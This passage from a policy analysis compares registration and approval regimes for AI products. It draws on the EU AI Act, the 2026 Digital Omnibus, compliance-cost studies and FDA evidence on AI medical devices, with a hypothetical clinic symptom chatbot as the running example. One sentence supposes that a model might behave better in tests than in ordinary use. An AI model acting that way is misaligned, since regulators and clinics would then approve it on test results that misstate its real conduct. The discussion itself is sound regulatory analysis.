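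The licensed-model test would overlap only partly with a test based on purpose. Suppose 2,500 of the 10,000 products have a purpose listed as risky, and 60% of them use a licensed model, the same share as in the whole market. The licensed-model test would then cover 1,500 of these products and miss the other 1,000. It would also cover 4,500 products with no listed purpose, including many summary buttons, so three-quarters of the products it covered would be included only because of the model they use.

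### New uses and trivial products

A list misses unforeseen dangers, while a test based on the model covers trivial products along with risky ones. Lawmakers can reduce this trade-off by using different tests for different duties.

The most promising approach is to use a broad test for registration and a narrow one for approval. In the hypothetical market, the state could register the 7,000 products that either use a licensed model or have a listed purpose, and require approval only for the 2,500 with listed purposes. The summary button would then need only a short entry in the register. If officials later learned that people were using a registered product dangerously, they would already know who was responsible for it. The drawback is that someone would have to keep thousands of entries about harmless software accurate.

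ControlAI's automatic approval for applications similar to existing ones would also limit the burden, but someone would have to decide what counts as similar. Two chatbots with the same model and almost the same instructions could pose very different risks if one serves office workers and the other serves people in distress. Automatic approval would be safe only if the test for similarity covered the users and the setting as well as the software.

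Exemptions can remove many trivial products from a broad test. A state could exempt personal use, internal experiments and minor tasks of the kind described in Article 6(3). But every exemption gives companies a reason to describe their products as exempt. The EU's requirement to register exempted systems is a sensible precaution, because an authority can check the entries for improbable claims. If a fifth of the 2,500 products with listed purposes claimed the exemption, officials could read all 500 entries.

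The usual remedy for missed uses is to let officials amend the list. The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add or remove uses, or change the conditions for the exemption, without new legislation. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a new use must pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. This prevents officials from adding a use just because it is in the news, but the comparison is hard to make. An official would have to decide, for example, whether emotional dependence on a chatbot is as serious as an unfair rejection by an employer.

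A more important limit is that, under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and neither health advice nor emotional support is one of them. It probably could not add general chatbots used for therapy on its own, however strong the evidence of harm. Parliament and the Council would have to change the law. They can act fairly quickly (the Digital Omnibus took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to adoption), but only when enough governments and members of parliament agree that a problem is urgent. A broader power to list a new use temporarily, perhaps for a year, would let a regulator respond while legislators decided whether to keep the listing.

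The Omnibus also contains an alternative to relying on what a provider declares. It bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, even if that was never the systems' intended purpose. The ban applies if a system's design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A similar test for therapy would depend on whether people foreseeably use a chatbot as a therapist and whether its maker has prepared for this, for example by testing how it responds to someone who is suicidal.

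Foreseeability would be harder to judge for therapy than for images. It is clear whether an image shows someone's body, but a conversation about a bad day can turn into something like therapy without anyone intending it. A test that covered every product someone might confide in would include the coding agent. To keep the test manageable, officials could set a user threshold and ask only the makers of very widely used general products to report how people use them. In the hypothetical market, that would mean about 100 companies at most.

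European law already uses size to decide who supervises some AI systems. Under the Omnibus, the Commission supervises those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, a status that depends on how many people in the EU use them. It starts from the risk assessments that these companies must already carry out under the Digital Services Act. Size does not make a system high-risk under the AI Act. But the provider of a large chatbot with this status would have to examine some of the harms that the chatbot's stated purpose leaves out, while the provider of a small one with equally dependent users would not.

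## What deployers would have to file and do

The maker of a covered product would fill in a register entry, which takes little time and mostly repeats facts the maker already knows. It would also have duties for as long as the product stayed in use, some of them shared with the organisations using it. The EU's AI Act contains both requirements, although most of its duties for high-risk systems have yet to start.

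### The entry in the EU database

An EU provider must register itself and its high-risk system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. This applies to uses listed in Annex III, such as CV screening and credit scoring (European Commission, *Article 49*). According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database, a company first registers as a provider and proves its identity. It then completes an online form for each system and attaches the instructions for use and a declaration that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements.

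The form has 13 fields, one of them optional, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page. They include the system's trade name, its intended purpose, the data it uses, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on the market. The form has no field for the model the system runs on. A provider might mention the model when describing how the system works, but it does not have to. If a popular model turned out to have a dangerous fault, officials could not reliably search the database for the products built on it. Chinese firms already have to display the name of the model they use, and an extra field would add almost no burden for European providers.

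Public bodies in the EU also file as deployers. A town that buys a system for assessing benefit claims must register itself, select the provider's entry for the system and record its own use. It must also summarize its assessment of how the system affects fundamental rights and, if data protection law requires one, its privacy assessment. The town may not use the system if the provider has not registered it.

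Private EU deployers do not have to register, though they may do so voluntarily under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 131*. One likely reason is that a product can have thousands of business customers, and registering each one would make the database much larger. Another is that people can rarely choose a different public body, such as a benefits office, the way they might choose a different company. But job applicants often have little choice either, and they could look up a CV-screening tool in the database without finding out which employers use it.

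*Article 71* requires most of the database to be public and machine-readable, and to name the people responsible for each registration. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even in that section, providers of high-risk systems fill in only seven of the 13 fields, and public bodies leave out the summaries of their assessments. This secrecy may protect police methods, but it covers some of the systems whose mistakes could lead to a person being wrongly detained or refused asylum. Providers register critical infrastructure systems, such as those for electricity or water supply, at the national level, and Article 49 does not require countries to publish those entries.

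### Exempted systems and the charge of paperwork

A provider must also register a system with a listed use even if it considers the system exempt for performing only a minor task. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this requirement. Providers would only have had to document their own assessment before launch, as Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Slides on the proposal, published by the Council of the EU, described the registration burden as "not justified" for systems that are not high-risk.

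KIBV (2026), the German AI association, had campaigned for the removal and welcomed it. EAIF (2025), which speaks for European AI companies, had asked lawmakers more generally to remove or narrow rules that "add burden without safety gain". The complaint has some force, because a company can complete a form accurately without making its product any safer, and Article 49 does not require an official to read the form.

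In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the change. They warned that it would significantly undermine accountability and encourage providers to claim exemptions they did not deserve to avoid public scrutiny (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, they also wanted the public and regulators to be able to trace these systems.

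Their argument is convincing because each provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. Without an entry, a regulator might not know that a provider had claimed an exemption, and so would have no reason to ask for its assessment. The benefit comes from exposing false claims, so it holds even if some exempted systems are not dangerous, provided someone checks the entries.

Parliament and the Council kept the requirement in the amending law of July 2026. In its preamble, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Lawmakers simplified the form by cutting two of its nine fields, a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available. (They forgot to remove a reference to the deleted list of countries from Article 49.)

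The summary was the more useful of the two. An outsider can now see that the provider of a CV tool claims it performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why. Regulators can still request the full assessment, but a journalist or a rejected applicant cannot. The cut also saves providers little work, since they must write down their reasons anyway.

### When the EU's duties start

The same law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. EAIF had asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months. Lawmakers gave listed uses 16 months and regulated products 12. The main dates, which also appear in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), are:

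| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission must specify where existing product-safety law makes some of the AI Act's duties unnecessary |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring products after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for listed uses, such as CV screening |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
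| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply, including older ones |

Lawmakers chose fixed dates for the duties to start, and Paul, Weiss points out that these apply whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards.

The starting date for registration is less clear. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 49, which requires registration, is in a different section. On a literal reading, Article 49 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is hard to see what a provider would have to register before then.

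Products already on sale when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. The exemption also covers copies sold after that date. If the chatbot firm made its first sale to a private clinic in July 2028, it could keep selling the same version to other private clinics for years without meeting the new requirements. Few AI products stay unchanged for that long, but the rule gives firms a reason to launch before the deadline and put off improvements afterwards.

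### What the organisation using the system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of EU deployers, and the clinics are the deployers of the symptom chatbot. Each clinic would have to follow the firm's instructions for using it. If those instructions required a nurse to be on duty, the clinic could not leave the chatbot to answer patients alone overnight. The people overseeing the chatbot would also need the training and authority to intervene, so a clinic could not rely on a receptionist who noticed a worrying conversation but was not allowed to phone the patient.

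Other duties depend on what the clinic controls. It must keep any automatic system logs under its control for at least six months, though the chatbot firm may hold them all. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty has little effect while patients type their own messages, but it would matter if the clinic connected the chatbot to its medical records.

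If a clinic has reason to think the chatbot may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, the clinic must stop using it and tell the firm and the national authority. It must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the firm and then to the authority. The definition of a serious incident, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes deaths and serious harm to health that a system causes indirectly. If a patient died because the chatbot's reassuring answer delayed her treatment, the clinic would therefore have to report it.

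The clinic can report such a death only if someone there connects it to the chatbot, which is difficult if the patient never mentioned using it. Article 26 also does not require the clinic to tell the model's developer, so the developer might learn of a fault that affects many products only if one of its customers passed on the report.

Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Any organisation that uses a system with a listed use to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. A job applicant should therefore learn that an employer is using AI to assess her, even though the employer is not in the database. The notice does not have to name the product, so she may still be unable to find its entry.

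Some organisations seem unprepared for these duties. A consultant writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeatedly found that EU deployers lacked evidence of how they used and monitored their systems. A common mistake was assuming that compliance was the vendor's job. This is one adviser's experience with clients who had sought help, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

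### Assessing the effect on people's rights

Some organisations must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first put an AI system to a listed use. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to complete an assessment, even though a biased hiring tool can violate applicants' right to equal treatment.

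A town using AI to help decide benefit claims would describe how the system fits into its work, how often and for how long the town will use it, and which groups it may affect. The town would then have to identify specific harms, such as wrongly rejecting people whose income varies from month to month. It would also explain how staff oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how claimants can complain.

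The town sends the results to the national authority but does not need the authority's permission to start. The assessment is therefore closer to notification than to approval, and much of its value depends on whether the town changes its plans after finding a problem.

In similar cases, an organisation may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Under the 2026 amendments it can also refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and the Commission's AI Office must supply a questionnaire. These shortcuts save time, but a provider's general assessment might miss that a particular town has many seasonal workers with irregular incomes. The town must update the information if circumstances change.

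Article 27 does not cover products that are high-risk only because of product-safety law. A public hospital could therefore use the symptom chatbot without assessing its effects on patients' rights, unless another law required it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard and that national authorities may require more of public bodies. If that is right, a country could close this gap for its public hospitals. It would have less freedom to add duties for providers, because the EU has fully harmonised those.

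### What an approval regime would add

EU providers of high-risk systems already have to state what their products are for, test them and monitor them after sale. Under an approval regime, they would submit much of the same material, some of which would have to be more specific, and officials would judge it before launch.

The declared purpose would need limits that officials could test. "Provides health information" could cover almost any medical product. A better declaration would be that the chatbot advises adult patients of staffed clinics whether to treat a symptom at home, book an appointment or call an ambulance. The firm would then need a new decision from officials before offering it to parents of young children.

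The firm would also have to submit its test results, including the failures. A chatbot that answers 98% of questions well might still miss half of all strokes, so officials would need results for each kind of emergency, along with the test conversations and the exact version that the firm tested.

A monitoring plan would describe how the firm will look for harm after launch. For example, a nurse might review 200 conversations a month, and clinics might report every patient who needed emergency care within two days of a reassuring answer. The plan should also specify which results would make the firm withdraw the chatbot. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for EU monitoring plans, and the template due in September 2027 will be voluntary. Firms can therefore adapt their plans more easily, but an approval authority would need some common measures to compare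 chatbots.

The application would also name a responsible person. The EU database already names the person who registered the system and can legally represent the company. For approval, naming someone who can take the product off the market would make more sense, because a junior compliance officer without that power could be blamed for harm but couldn't stop it.

Finally, a regulator might charge a fee. Suppose each review costs $20,000 and applicants pay the full cost. The fee would be 5% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $400,000 a year, but 0.005% for one that takes in $400 million. A regulator could charge small firms less, but larger firms or taxpayers would have to make up the difference. The regulator should also charge the same fee whether or not it approves the product, so that its income does not depend on granting approval.

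### A specimen entry for the clinic chatbot

The example below combines fields from the EU database with items an approval regime might add. The company and details are invented. The EU database would not normally include this chatbot, because the database covers listed uses and the chatbot is high-risk as a medical device. The database's fields are still a useful model for a broader register.

| Item | Specimen entry | Who can supply it |
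|---|---|---|
| **EU fields** | | |
| Provider | Example Care BV, Ghent, with contact details | Firm |
| Trade name and reference | Example Care Symptom Guide, version 3.2 | Firm |
| Intended purpose | Advises adult patients of staffed clinics whether to treat a symptom at home, book an appointment or call an ambulance | Firm |
| Data used and operating logic | Takes the patient's age and typed symptoms, adds the firm's instructions, sends both to an outside model and filters the answer | Firm; only the developer can explain how the model was trained |
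| Status and countries | On the market in Belgium and the Netherlands | Firm |
| Certificate | Number, expiry date and scanned copy | Firm, from the outside body that assessed the product |
| Declaration of conformity | Signed by the firm's director | Firm, relying partly on the developer's information |
| Instructions for use | A nurse must be on duty whenever the chatbot is available | Firm |
| **Possible additions for approval** | | |
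| Model | Name, exact version and licence number | Developer |
| Known weaknesses of the model | Tends to underrate symptoms when patients write in a second language | Developer, unless the firm finds them in its own tests |
| Tests of the model's dangerous abilities | Reference number of the developer's confidential file | Developer |
| Tests of the chatbot | Results for each type of emergency, including every failure | Firm |
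| Monitoring plan | Monthly review of 200 conversations; reports from clinics | Firm and clinics |
| Responsible person | Medical director, who can withdraw the product | Firm |
| Notice of model changes | Developer gives 60 days' warning | Developer, by contract |

Once the firm had finished the underlying assessment, it could complete most of the EU fields in an afternoon. The exception is the declaration of conformity, because signing it makes the firm responsible for the whole system, including a model whose training it did not see. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement meant to give the firm enough information to take on that responsibility, but the firm cannot easily check what the developer says.

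Most of the items that would help officials judge the chatbot's safety are among the additions, and the developer controls several of them. If the authority collected those from the developer once for each model version, small firms would not each have to request them.

### Estimates of the cost

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal about 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission also expected organisations using such a system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

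Users' combined costs could easily exceed the provider's. If 100 clinics used the chatbot and each spent that much on oversight, together they would spend €500,000 to €800,000 a year. Careful clinics already do some of this work, so the additional cost of the law would be lower.

The Commission's calculations used an hourly wage of €32, which Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, criticised as too low for skilled AI and compliance staff. If the €6,000 to €7,000 were all labour, it would cover roughly 190 to 220 hours at that wage. At €80 an hour, the same work would cost €15,000 to €17,500.

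A larger disagreement was over whether to count the cost of the quality management system, the written procedures that providers must have for designing, testing and correcting products. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included it when he estimated that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. Commission staff said counting it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

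Mueller's figure drew on a study by CEPS, a Brussels research institute. CEPS (2021) replied that it had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up an entirely new quality management system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The first year would cost €264,400 to €401,400, so Mueller's figure was near the top of the range. Voss later described €400,000 as the minimum, which the study does not support. CEPS also stressed that only a company with no existing system would pay the full amount, and that later products would cost less.

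The right estimate therefore depends on the firm. The chatbot firm makes medical software, so it should already have most of these procedures. A start-up selling its first CV-screening tool may have none, and the Commission's 2021 figure is probably far too low for it.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a newer Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, even for products already subject to safety and quality-management rules. This is higher than the 2021 figure, but Mills does not explain the calculation, so it is hard to tell why. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the Commission's estimates of what businesses would save under the Omnibus "overly simplistic and one-sided".

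Developers of large models can absorb such costs more easily. In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society estimated that complying with proposed rules for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build one. It made cautious assumptions, including San Francisco salaries, five staff working full-time for three months, and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one. The percentage is low mainly because large models are expensive to build. A product maker that rents access to a model has no comparable investment to spread the cost over.

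### Small firms

Much of the cost of compliance is the same whether a product has ten customers or a million. CEPS's first-year figures would equal 26% to 40% of annual revenue for a firm with revenue of €1 million and no quality management system, but at most 0.04% for a firm with revenue of €1 billion.

The best-known evidence that such costs drive products off the market concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economists Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that in the long run consumers lost about a third of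 the benefit they got from apps.

The study is a serious warning about a broad AI register, but its figures do not apply directly to one. The GDPR covers almost any app that handles personal data, including free apps that earned too little to justify any legal work. Requiring approval only for high-risk products would affect far fewer firms, though each would pay more. The study's estimate of consumers' losses also leaves out the value of better privacy, just as a count of medical chatbots that closed would leave out the harm to patients that the closures might have prevented.

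There is little evidence yet about the AI Act itself. The appliedAI Institute studied German start-ups and found that their funding did not yet reflect compliance costs. Investors may expect the costs to be manageable, or they may be waiting for the duties to take effect.

The AI Act lets small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept. The Omnibus extended that option to somewhat larger companies and let all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, which had been reserved for the very smallest. The EDPB and EDPS were concerned about easing duties based on a company's headcount, since AI products can spread so widely. A firm of five people could sell the symptom chatbot to enough clinics to reach a million patients. It would be safer to base relief on how many people a product affects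 and how badly it could harm them, and to help small firms with dangerous products through lower fees and free advice instead of weaker tests.

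## What it would take to approve a product

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes one way for officials to decide whether to allow a product once a firm has applied, called approval regulation. The regulator requires the firm to run tests before a further step, such as putting the product on sale, and uses the results to decide whether to permit that step. Approval regulation therefore needs both required testing and a veto. Many laws require tests but give officials no veto, and some provide a veto but require little testing.

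The two powers strengthen each other. Officials can insist on a particular kind of test because the firm cannot sell the product until it satisfies them. The firm tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is usually higher than its own. Most of the cost of approval therefore comes from the experiments rather than the official decision. A firm with more products on the way also wants to keep the regulator's good opinion, so the veto affects its conduct long after any one decision.

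### From frontier models to single products

Carpenter and Ezell take their conditions for approval mainly from drug regulation. They find that frontier models meet these conditions poorly, though they think better tests and experience with lighter rules could improve the fit. Several of their objections are weaker for a product with one stated purpose, such as the symptom chatbot.

| Condition | Difficulty with a frontier model | The symptom chatbot |
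|---|---|---|
| A definable product | It has many uses, and other firms can modify it | One version has one declared purpose, but the model inside it may change |
| Measurable risk | Nobody can assign probabilities to some of the worst harms | Testers can count missed emergencies |
| Observable conduct | Developers can build and test models in private | Clinics know what they have bought, but the firm can still test in private |
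| Enforceable bans | People can steal a model or train one abroad | Clinics can refuse an unapproved product, but patients can turn to a general chatbot |

A drug is the same molecule in every pill, so a regulator can pool evidence from thousands of patients. A frontier model is no longer the same product everywhere once customers fine-tune it or build software around it. A numbered version of a chatbot for clinics, with fixed instructions and a named model, is closer to a drug, because every clinic that uses it adds to the same body of evidence.

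Measuring risk is perhaps the most important obstacle that Carpenter and Ezell identify. Drug regulators have decades of data on liver damage, whereas the worst harms from frontier models may be ones nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The chatbot's main dangers are much more familiar, since doctors know which symptoms suggest a stroke and how much harm a delay can do.

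A regulator can also work out how large a test it needs. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the chatbot misses fewer than 1% of strokes. The chatbot would have to handle about 300 stroke cases without a miss, because one that missed 1% would get through 300 cases by luck only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If one conversation in 1,000 involved a stroke, it would take about 300,000 conversations to find 300 strokes, so most of the test would have to use recorded or scripted cases. Those cases might not include the patient who mentions a numb arm in passing while asking about something else. The model might also behave better in tests than in ordinary use, and any product built on it would have the same problem.

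Tests remain almost as hard to observe. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside statisticians and public registers, so a company would struggle to hide one. A chatbot firm, however, could run its test ten times in an afternoon and submit the best result. To prevent this, a regulator could keep some test cases secret and run them itself through a test account of the kind Guangzhou already requires.

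Other objections become stronger for products. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, and there are far more product makers than frontier developers. Citing a 2023 report by Stein and Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, they accept that regulators may want to approve what deployers do as well as developers. But deployers often lack the developers' resources and inside knowledge of the model. Approving products therefore depends on getting evidence from developers, as the FDA has recently recognised.

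Medicine also has institutions that most AI markets lack. Insurers rarely pay for treatments outside the official system, and doctors can lose their licences. Clinics could help enforce approval of the chatbot by refusing to buy unapproved versions, but nobody would do this for a consumer app that people download at home.

American drug approval grew out of weaker powers. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let officials inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block new ones. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug worked in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that registration and incident reports could similarly prepare regulators to approve AI, but add that the most severe harms might occur before a regulator had learned enough. Starting with lighter rules is less dangerous for most products, because they would usually harm one patient or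 applicant at a time and officials could intervene after the first cases, though too late for the people already harmed.

### The maker, an outside body or the regulator

The maker normally does most of the testing, no matter who decides whether to approve the product. In October 2026, groups representing American health care providers asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is a good reason to make companies run the tests and answer for the results, but a weaker reason to let them judge those results, because a firm that has spent two years on a chatbot will be tempted to interpret ambiguous results optimistically. Letting the maker decide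 makes most sense when mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice, as with a tool that formats documents.

An accredited outside body has less reason than the developer to be overly optimistic about a product, and a country can accredit more of them as applications increase. But applicants usually choose and pay their assessor, so a strict assessor may lose business. A regulator could assign assessors itself and re-examine a random sample of their decisions.

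The FDA already lets accredited third parties review some devices, but the evidence from AI devices is inconclusive about how well they do it. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 5.5% of the devices eligible for such a review and 4.1% of the rest. The pattern reversed once they adjusted for other differences, but both results were too uncertain to be confident in. Their data also do not show which of the eligible devices a third party had reviewed.

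A regulator sees applications from competing firms, so it may notice that three chatbots built on the same model all miss the same symptom. It can hold a developer's confidential file and answer to a legislature for its decisions. It is also likely to be slower than an accredited body and more exposed to political pressure. It is probably most practical for the regulator to decide on the first products of a new kind and publish the tests it used. Accredited bodies could then apply those tests to later products, with the regulator checking a sample.

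### How medical devices reach the American market

American law sorts medical devices into three classes, from low risk to high risk, and makers have three main routes to market. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list at the end of August 2024:

| Route | Kind of device | What the maker must show | AI devices |
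|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one | 877 |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right | 22 |
| Premarket approval | Usually high-risk | The device meets the strictest evidence requirements of the three | 2 |

The other two devices were exempt from 510(k) clearance. About 97% therefore took a route that does not require the maker to test the device on patients in a study planned in advance. Officials can still refuse clearance, and makers do submit other tests, such as measurements of accuracy on old scans. By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, the FDA has a real veto, but the accompanying experiment can be slight.

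The list has grown quickly. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives a total of 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the previous year's total as 1,451 and reports that none of the devices uses generative AI or runs on a large language model. The FDA's experience with AI is therefore almost entirely with software that gives a limited range of answers.

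The FDA recently cleared a product closer to those discussed here, a system from Aidoc that uses a single foundation model to flag many urgent conditions on medical scans. Ynetnews' *FDA approves Aidoc’s first-of-its-kind AI triage platform for emergency and outpatient imaging* reports that, in the studies submitted to the agency, the system caught an average of 97% of the scans that showed a condition and correctly left 98% of the others unflagged. Officials could judge a product built on a general model because the company had named the conditions it was meant to find. A chatbot faces a harder test because it can recognise an emergency correctly but describe it in words that fail to alarm the patient.

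### The clinical evidence behind authorised devices

Windecker and colleagues found that makers had reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices. According to the documents, 218 devices had no such study. The documents for the other 180 didn't include this information. At least 193 of the studies analysed existing data, and only 12 were randomised trials, in which people are assigned at random to get the new device or not. Fewer than a third of the studies gave separate results for men and women.

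*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in an older sample, the FDA's decision summaries for 691 devices authorised up to July 2023. Six summaries reported a randomised trial, and three reported outcomes for patients, such as survival. Where a summary gave the sample size, the median was 300 people. If a tenth of those people had the disease, a device that found all 30 cases might still miss almost 10% of cases in wider use.

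In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices and judged that only three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients. The title overstates what they could establish, because they found trials by following links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any trial without a link. In a smaller and earlier sample, Windecker and colleagues counted 53 devices with prospective or randomised studies.

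Even with this correction, few of these devices have public evidence that they improve anyone's health. How much this matters depends on the product. If software marks possible fractures for a radiologist who will look at the scan anyway, its accuracy on old scans may be enough evidence. But patients use the symptom chatbot alone and act on its advice, so its maker should have to show that people with dangerous symptoms understand the advice and seek help. A test of the chatbot's medical knowledge would not show this.

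A product can perform very differently in use from what buyers expect. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool that more than half of American hospitals had installed. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

### Recalls

Makers have recalled only a small share of AI devices, but many of the recalls came early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%). Of those recalls, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Part of that difference may arise because so many AI devices are too new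 to have had a late recall.

Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. This seems to support requiring more evidence before sale. Ren and colleagues later analysed the same 903 devices as Windecker's team and found a similar unadjusted difference: 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one.

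The difference shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for more device features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, their model estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, but the ranges around these estimates were wide and overlapped. Devices with no reported information about a study had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as those with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference. Whether a device included hardware mattered far more. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

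The link between missing studies and recalls is therefore plausible but uncertain. The two analyses cover largely the same devices, so they do not independently confirm each other. Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a missing precautionary statement as well as for images that could appear flipped and lead to a wrong diagnosis. A chatbot that missed one stroke in ten might never be recalled, because nobody would connect the strokes to the chatbot.

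### Generative AI at the FDA

The FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices by autumn 2026, a government spokesperson confirmed to MedTech Dive. It had given a few such tools "breakthrough" status, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. Its advisory committee on digital health discussed generative devices in November 2024 and again a year later, in a meeting on mental health. Experts at the later meeting wanted the agency to distinguish products that people buy for themselves from those a clinician prescribes and supervises, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*.

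On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which drew hundreds of comments by the October deadline (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). The FDA stresses on the paper's web page that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

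The FDA suggests judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong answer. The symptom chatbot would rank high on consequences and near the middle on autonomy, since it advises patients but doesn't act for them. Covington notes that the agency does not explain how these ratings would map onto the existing device classes or which generative tools count as devices. The chatbot's developer would need to know both to plan its tests.

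The FDA is also considering a "competency-based assessment", because nobody can test every possible conversation. It is modelled on how doctors qualify, through exams, supervision and public reporting. The comparison is useful if the model is actually supervised. A doctor who passes an exam has also spent years with patients, but a model may do well on exam questions and still mishandle a worried person who describes the same symptoms badly.

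When a product is built on someone else's model, the FDA would judge the finished device, and its maker would have to show that it is safe and effective. The model's developer could choose to give the agency a confidential "master file", which device makers could cite with the developer's permission. Filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). This is similar to the shared file that would let the chatbot firm rely on evidence it had never read. A developer with little interest in medicine could decline to file one, and device makers using its model would then have to apply without it.

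Some generative tools are reaching patients by other means. Under a pilot called TEMPO, makers of selected devices can skip certain pre-sale requirements while they collect data on real use through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans (Reuter (2026), in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. Other companies design products that stay just outside the legal definition of a device, such as tools for paperwork or general wellness. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that firms were waiting for clearer rules because "No one really wants to be the guinea pig." A definable product is thus easier to regulate than a general model, but its maker has some freedom to design it so that it falls outside the regulator's authority.

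### Which tests are worth requiring

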